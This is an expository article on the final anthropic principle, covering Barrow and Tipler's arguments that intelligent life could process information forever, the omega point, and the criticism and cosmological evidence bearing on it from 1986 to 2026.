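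The energy ultimately comes from gravity. As the universe collapses, its gravitational energy becomes more and more negative, so energy in other forms can grow without limit. Dyson had objected that life in a closed universe would need infinite energy, and Barrow and Tipler answer that the collapse would supply it.

Waste heat is again a problem, because life that fills a closed universe has no outside to radiate into. In Barrow and Tipler's account, life releases the heat into the background radiation, which makes the temperature rise faster, as t^(−1/2). The total still becomes infinite, though more slowly, as t^(−1/2). All these results are upper limits. They mean that a shortage of energy would not stop life, but they do not describe a machine that could use the energy.

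### Event horizons and the omega point

Living things and their parts also have to remain able to communicate. In a closed universe that collapses evenly in all directions, a signal sent one second before the end can travel only one light-second. Each observer's event horizon, the boundary beyond which events can never send that observer a signal, therefore shrinks until even the parts of a single being can no longer communicate.

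Thinking faster would not help. The region an observer can reach has a radius proportional to t, so its volume is proportional to t³, while the energy density rises only as t⁻². The energy within reach therefore shrinks in proportion to t, but infinite processing requires it to grow.

Barrow and Tipler therefore need the universe to end in an omega point, a final collapse with no event horizons, so that all regions stay in contact to the end. They cite a theorem that only a closed universe can end in an omega point. Tipler's companion paper, *Cosmological Limits on Computation* (1986), concludes that infinite processing and storage are possible only in a closed universe that ends this way.

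Shear could in principle remove the horizons. Near the end, an uneven universe typically shrinks in two directions while stretching in the third, and the directions keep exchanging roles. When one direction shrinks fast enough, light can travel all the way round the universe in that direction. If this happened in every direction infinitely often, no event horizons would remain, but this is very unlikely to happen naturally. On page 640 Barrow and Tipler report indications that the probability is zero in models without matter.

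Barrow and Tipler propose on page 673 that life could make the universe collapse in each direction in turn, fast enough to remove the horizon in that direction. The changes of direction are chaotic, so a small force at the right moment can greatly alter what follows, and life that had spread through the whole universe could apply such forces everywhere. Earlier in the chapter, they work out a smaller case of the same idea. Crashing a billion-tonne asteroid into the Sun would change the Sun's momentum by about one part in 10¹⁶. Given enough time, that could turn a distant pass by another star into a close encounter that throws one of the two stars out of the Galaxy.

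Barrow and Tipler do not show that anyone could steer a universe. They leave open how far chaos would limit control, since the chaos that makes small forces effective also makes their results hard to predict. Steering would also require matter to exert different stresses in different directions, and the oscillations to continue to the very end without quantum effects stopping them. Here Barrow and Tipler reason backwards from the final principle. If it is true and the universe is closed, matter must have whatever properties the steering requires.

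### Memory near the end

Keeping records would be difficult too. In a closed universe that starts to contract fairly soon, the whole sky would be as bright as the surface of the Sun by the time distances had shrunk to a thousandth of their present size. At a billionth, atomic nuclei would break up. Life would have to store information in the states of individual particles, and each state would need more energy than the random motion of heat, or it would be erased. As the temperature rose, life would have to keep moving its records to heavier particles, but not too heavy, because making those would use up the shear energy.

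On page 672 Barrow and Tipler turn this into a rough range. When the typical thermal energy is E gigaelectronvolts, particle states must exist with energies above E and below a limit of at most E³. (One gigaelectronvolt is about the energy in the mass of a proton.) At a thermal energy of 1,000, for example, life would need particle states between 1,000 and a billion gigaelectronvolts. The final principle is incompatible with the "great desert" that many physicists of the time expected, in which there are no new particles between about 100 and 10¹⁵ gigaelectronvolts.

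In an ever-expanding universe, the difficulty is finding enough material to store information. Theories of the time predicted that protons would decay after about 10³¹ years, eventually leaving mainly electrons and positrons as matter. An electron and a positron can orbit each other as an atom called positronium, which could store one bit in the relative direction of their spins. Barrow and Tipler think an open universe would expand too fast for enough of these atoms to form.

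### The predictions

If the properties of matter do not change, the particles that life will need in the far future must already be possible. Barrow and Tipler therefore claim that physicists can test the final principle now.

| Prediction | Reason | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| The universe is closed, or possibly flat. | An open universe would have too little positronium for memory. | 670, 675 |
| New particle states exist at higher and higher energies, but their number does not grow exponentially. | Heat would erase records in lighter states, and too many states would drain the shear energy. | 672–673 |
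| There are no massless scalar fields, which have a strength but no direction at each point. | They would stop the oscillations that can remove horizons. | 666 |
| Entropy does not fall during a collapse, and time does not run in a circle. | Life must be able to keep processing and storing new information. | 674 |
| No positive cosmological constant drives the expansion. | It would create event horizons and bring processing to an end. | 668 |

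Some of these predictions are firmer than others. In the book's introduction, Barrow and Tipler allow endless life only in a closed universe, but on page 670 they also allow it in a flat one and call the result "very tentative". On page 675 they call the preference for a closed universe "only a weak prediction".

The prediction about the cosmological constant is much clearer. If the constant is positive and the universe does not collapse before it takes over, the expansion becomes exponential and distant regions permanently lose contact. Ćirković and Radujkov add that the resulting horizon has a temperature of around 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The universe cannot cool below that, so the energy needed to process a bit stops falling and Dyson's hibernation fails as well. A negative constant would not cause this problem for Barrow and Tipler, because it would make the universe collapse.

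## The final principle against criticism and evidence, 1986 to 2026

Martin Gardner, a writer on mathematics and pseudoscience, reviewed Barrow and Tipler's book in The New York Review of Books in May 1986. In *WAP, SAP, PAP, & FAP*, Gardner (1986) accepted the weak principle as a trivial truth but wrote that the final one took Barrow and Tipler "out of science altogether into clouds of metaphysics and fantasy". He called the final principle the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle. He also quoted the book's closing lines, in which life at the omega point controls all matter in every logically possible universe and has stored all possible knowledge. Barrow and Tipler add in a footnote that a theologian might call such life omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient.

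He said little about the physics and misstated Barrow and Tipler's reason for the principle. According to him, they think life cannot die out because a universe without observers would undo its own reality, as in Wheeler's participatory principle. But they had set aside quantum effects of that kind.

Tipler replied that December. He wrote that the final principle "merely hypothesizes that the laws of physics are benign" and allow intelligent machines to exist for all future time, so physicists could test it with thermodynamics, particle physics and cosmology. Gardner answered only, "I'm speechless."

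Tipler was right that the idea has testable consequences, but his reply claims only that physics permits life to last for ever, whereas the book claims that life will last for ever. Even if physics permits it, life might still destroy itself next century. A failed physical test would count against both claims, since life cannot last for ever if physics forbids it, but a successful test would support only the weaker one.

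The reply also depends on who counts as a survivor. Tipler expected only machines to last. He argued that an intelligent machine would be as much a person as a human being, and that restricting its reproduction would be as wrong as restricting people's reproduction because of their skin colour. If he was mistaken about machines being people, information processing could go on for ever with nobody there to experience it.

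### The last instant of a collapse

In Barrow and Tipler's model, the total information processed becomes infinite only if their equations hold right up to the end of the universe. General relativity probably fails about one Planck time before the end, when quantum effects on gravity become large. A total that grows as t^(−2/3), where t is the time remaining, increases about 10³⁴-fold between one year before the end and that point, so it is still finite.

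In his reply, *The ultimate fate of life in universes which undergo inflation* (1992), Tipler found that life could not continue for ever in the standard inflationary models, because its complexity would reach a limit and it would then die out or repeat itself. He argued that in a closed universe, quantum gravity would let life go on becoming more complex even below the Planck length, if the quantum state of the universe met a condition proposed by Wheeler. No experiment has come near that scale. Tipler said in a 2024 interview that almost all of the computation would take place below the Planck length.

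### Predictions from *The Physics of Immortality*

In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler identified the omega point with God and predicted that computers near the end of time would resurrect the dead by simulating them exactly. Ellis, reviewing the book in *Nature*, called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". Ćirković, in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, found the book's religious language sometimes appropriate but "mostly just funny or absurd".

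In *Colonising the Galaxies*, the philosopher Graham Oppy objects that storing infinitely much information is not the same as knowing everything, and that the omega point need not have a property just because the universe comes ever closer to having it. (The numbers 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all positive, but they approach zero, which is not positive.) Oppy also notes that Tipler, after promising readers they would see their dead again, wrote in a later chapter, "I do not even believe in the Omega Point." Tipler thought the theory had a good chance of being right, but said its only support so far was its beauty.

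The book does make precise predictions. To send a signal once round a collapsing universe in one direction, life needs that direction to shrink by a factor of about 70. Life must do this in all three directions before the heat breaks up molecules, so that it can move its records to something more durable. Tipler concluded that the universe must grow to at least 70³, or 343,000, times its present size before it collapses. In a closed universe containing only matter, this means the density now exceeds the critical density by no more than about three parts in a million. Present measurements cannot detect an excess this small.

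Tipler proposed that once molecules failed, life would store information in waves that fill the whole universe. Life would have to slow the universe's collapse during the transfer, using the Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their mass. The transfer would be most likely to succeed if the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field, were as heavy as the theory allowed. From this, Tipler derived masses for the boson and for the top quark, which nobody had yet found.

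| Prediction in 1994 | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The top quark has a mass of 185 ± 20 gigaelectronvolts. | About 173 | Correct |
| The Higgs boson has a mass of 220 ± 20 gigaelectronvolts. | About 125 | Wrong by nearly five times the stated margin |
| The Hubble constant, the present expansion rate, is at most 45 kilometres per second per megaparsec. | About 67 to 74 | Wrong |
| Density variations in the early universe were equally strong on all scales. | Slightly stronger on large scales | Close, but wrong |

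The success with the top quark is not very impressive, because by late 1992 experiments had already narrowed its mass to between about 110 and 200 gigaelectronvolts, and Tipler's range covered more than a third of that interval.

The Higgs boson was the sharper test. The Big Questions' *This Particular God, at Least, Appears to Be Dead* (2011) said the theory was about to "fail spectacularly", and Nielsen's *PREdicted the Higgs Mass* (2012) gave the observed value as 126 ± 1. But Tipler had derived his figure from a particular scheme for transferring records, and life might use another. The failure therefore refutes the scheme but not the final principle. For the same reason, a correct figure would have been only weak evidence for the principle.

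In *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (Horgan, 2024), Tipler says that most of his predictions were wrong because he had expected the universe to accelerate while contracting, not while expanding, which he calls "the worst mistake of my life".

### The accelerating expansion

In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported measurements of distant exploding stars of a type that always reaches nearly the same peak brightness. Their apparent brightness therefore shows their distance, and the stretching of their light shows how much the universe has expanded since the explosion. The stars were fainter, and so farther away, than they would be if gravity had been slowing the expansion all along. The simplest explanation is a positive cosmological constant, which Barrow and Tipler had said would end information processing. The final principle therefore fails their test if the constant is real and permanent.

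Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, worked out the fate of life in such a universe. They put the event horizon about 18 billion light-years away. Every 150 billion years, the expansion would stretch the light from galaxies beyond our local supercluster by another factor of 5,000. After a little more than two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays from those galaxies would have wavelengths longer than the distance to the horizon, so nobody could detect them.

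The formula that Ćirković and Radujkov use gives a minimum horizon temperature of about 2.2×10⁻³⁰ kelvin for the measured constant and expansion rate. Each bit would then take at least 2.1×10⁻⁵³ joules, and the mass-energy of the Earth would be enough for about 3×10⁹⁴ bits, compared with 10⁶⁴ at today's temperature. Waiting for the universe to cool would therefore greatly increase the total but leave it finite. A refrigerator would use more energy than it saved. Life could collect more planets, but only a finite number lie within reach.

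### Life without a cosmological constant

Krauss and Starkman also argued that life must end in any universe that expands forever, even without a cosmological constant. Matter and radiation thin out too quickly for a civilization to gather an infinite amount of energy. Dyson's hibernating creatures would need alarm clocks, which use energy and eventually break, with nobody awake to repair them. A finite system also has only a finite number of energy states, so if every irreversible computation leaves it in a lower state, it must eventually reach the lowest.

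Dyson welcomed the attack in *Life in the Universe*, writing that it is "much better to be contradicted than to be ignored". According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), he replied that his argument still works if life resembles an analog computer, which uses continuously varying quantities, rather than a digital one.

In *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, Freese and Kinney answer the point about energy states. If the horizon keeps growing, longer wavelengths fit inside it, and these provide new states of ever lower energy. They admit that this is speculative and that it is unclear whether such a system still counts as finite.

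They also showed that acceleration alone need not rule out hibernation. Dark energy, the general name for whatever drives the acceleration, may thin out as space expands. If it thins out at all, and its pressure stays in a fixed ratio to its density, the temperature of the horizon falls as 1/t. Dyson's plan needs temperatures to fall only about as fast as t^(−3/8), so the horizon would not stop it. But as long as the expansion accelerates, material for new memory keeps moving out of reach. Life could then think for ever, but with limited memory, which would not satisfy Barrow and Tipler's third condition, that storage must grow without limit.

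In 2003 Barrow returned to the question with Hervik in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*. They studied open universes with shear, the uneven expansion that Barrow and Tipler had proposed as a source of power. Without dark energy, gravitational waves keep the shear going, so life can always run an engine on the temperature differences it causes, however small the shear. The total information processed will grow without limit even if the engine's efficiency falls towards zero, as long as it falls slowly enough.

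This energy comes from the shape of the expansion, so a civilization would not have to gather it from ever thinner matter, as it does in Krauss and Starkman's calculation. It would still need somewhere to keep its records, and in 1986 Barrow and Tipler thought an open universe would expand too fast for that. If the cosmological constant is positive, the temperature differences decay exponentially, and Barrow and Hervik call the eventual end of information processing "inevitable".

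### A version without "must"

Ćirković and Bostrom, in *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis*, dropped the claim that intelligence must arise and kept only the claim that it will never die out once it has arisen. They call this a hypothesis because observations can refute it.

The final anthropic principle could mean that at least one civilization will last forever, or that intelligence will always exist somewhere, even if every civilization eventually dies out. In the same way, a street can always have an open restaurant even though each restaurant eventually closes. The first meaning implies the second, but not the other way round. Ćirković and Bostrom chose the first because they wanted to know whether our own descendants could survive indefinitely.

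They concluded that no civilization could survive forever if it stayed in this universe. With a cosmological constant of the measured size, the exponential phase of the expansion has already begun, and the energy available to any civilization will run out. They therefore regard the original principle, which concerns a single universe, as refuted.

The remaining option is to leave our region of the universe. In Linde's version of inflation, new regions like ours keep forming, and a civilization might reach one through a wormhole, a hypothetical tunnel through space. But if such travel is possible, civilizations in much older regions have had plenty of time to come here, and we see no sign of them. The simplest explanation is that nobody can make the journey, in which case we couldn't escape this way either. The physicist Paul Davies had raised the same objection to theories of an infinitely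 old universe.

Ćirković and Bostrom suggest another explanation, that new regions form faster than civilizations can colonize them. This explains the absence of visitors only if colonists fall so far behind that their share of the regions shrinks towards zero. If they colonized half of all new regions, regions would still be forming faster than they were colonized, but we should expect about an even chance of finding visitors.

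The second meaning is easier to defend. If new universes keep forming forever and some of them produce intelligence, intelligence will always exist somewhere without having to travel. But each civilization would start from nothing and lose everything. Barrow and Tipler's first condition would not be met either, because it requires a single path along which information processing continues to the end of time.

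### Tipler's argument from unitarity

Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, accepts that his theory would be false if the acceleration continued for ever, but argues that known physics does not allow this. He starts from unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that the state of the universe at one time determines its state at every other time, so that no information is ever lost. The argument then has three steps:

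1. Black holes slowly evaporate. Hawking had argued that a black hole would destroy information if it evaporated completely, and in a universe that expanded for ever all of them would. The universe must therefore collapse first.
2. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region can hold. If event horizons formed during the collapse, Tipler argues, this bound would force the entropy of the universe towards zero, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The collapse must therefore end in an omega point.
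3. A collapse without horizons is infinitely improbable unless something steers it. Tipler knows of nothing except life that could do so, and concludes that life must survive to the end.

As Tipler insists, the survival of life is not among his assumptions. But the first step of his argument relies on a claim that many physicists reject. The astronomer Martin Rees told him so at a conference, and Hawking himself abandoned the claim in 2004. Tipler replied that other solutions to the puzzle need new laws of physics, whereas he can solve it by supposing that there are no event horizons. That reply is circular, because an omega point is by definition an end without event horizons.

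The third step has a similar fault. If a theory implied that a thousand tossed coins would all land heads, the sensible response would be to doubt the theory, not to infer that someone would arrange the coins. Tipler says that a collapse without horizons becomes the most probable outcome once life is steering towards it. This is true only if life still exists and can steer, which is what he set out to prove.

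He also needs a way to stop the acceleration. On his account, the universe accelerates because it contains more matter than antimatter, which keeps the Higgs field slightly above its lowest energy. He expects our descendants to convert matter completely into energy, through a process nobody has observed. Fusion in the Sun, by comparison, releases only 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass as energy. He argues that using up matter as fuel will let the Higgs field settle to its lowest energy, which will cancel the cosmological constant.

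The matter would have to disappear everywhere, but our descendants could travel only about 10 billion light-years. Tipler infers that other civilizations must exist, roughly one in each region of that size, to eliminate the matter our descendants could not reach. He has no observations of these civilizations and derives their existence from the universe's collapse, which itself depends on their work.

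Tipler does propose an experiment. If he is right about how matter formed, the cosmic background radiation should pass through poor conductors more easily than ordinary radiation of the same temperature does. He told Horgan that an apparatus funded by the investor Peter Thiel had detected the expected signal every time. Such a signal would bear on how matter formed in the early universe but not on whether life will survive.

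### Changing dark energy and a future collapse

All these refutations assume that dark energy stays constant, and recent measurements have put that in some doubt. In March 2025 the DESI team, which maps millions of galaxies, combined its data with measurements of the microwave background and supernovae. The combined data favoured changing dark energy over constant dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova catalogue the team used. Huang's more recent figure is slightly lower, and none of these figures is high enough to count as a discovery.

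If dark energy is changing, it could weaken for ever without the universe collapsing. Expansion stops only if something eventually outweighs the energy that drives it, such as positive curvature or the negative cosmological constant in Huang's model. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) calls most of the competing models of dark energy "dead ends for life".

A future collapse would remove the objection based on a permanent cosmological constant. That would reopen the question of the final principle but not confirm it, because an omega point needs a closed universe, and a negative cosmological constant makes even an infinite universe collapse. The DESI team's 2026 figure for curvature leans slightly towards an open universe, though by less than two standard deviations.

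A collapse within a few tens of billions of years, as in Huang's model, would also leave life too little time to fill the whole universe, which it must do before it can remove the horizons. Tipler expected the universe to start contracting in about 10¹⁸ years, tens of millions of times later. If space is closed and its curvature is about as large as the measurements allow (|Ωₖ| ≈ 0.002), the far side of the universe is about a trillion light-years away at today's scale. Light leaving the Earth now would cover less than a tenth of that distance before the universe ended.
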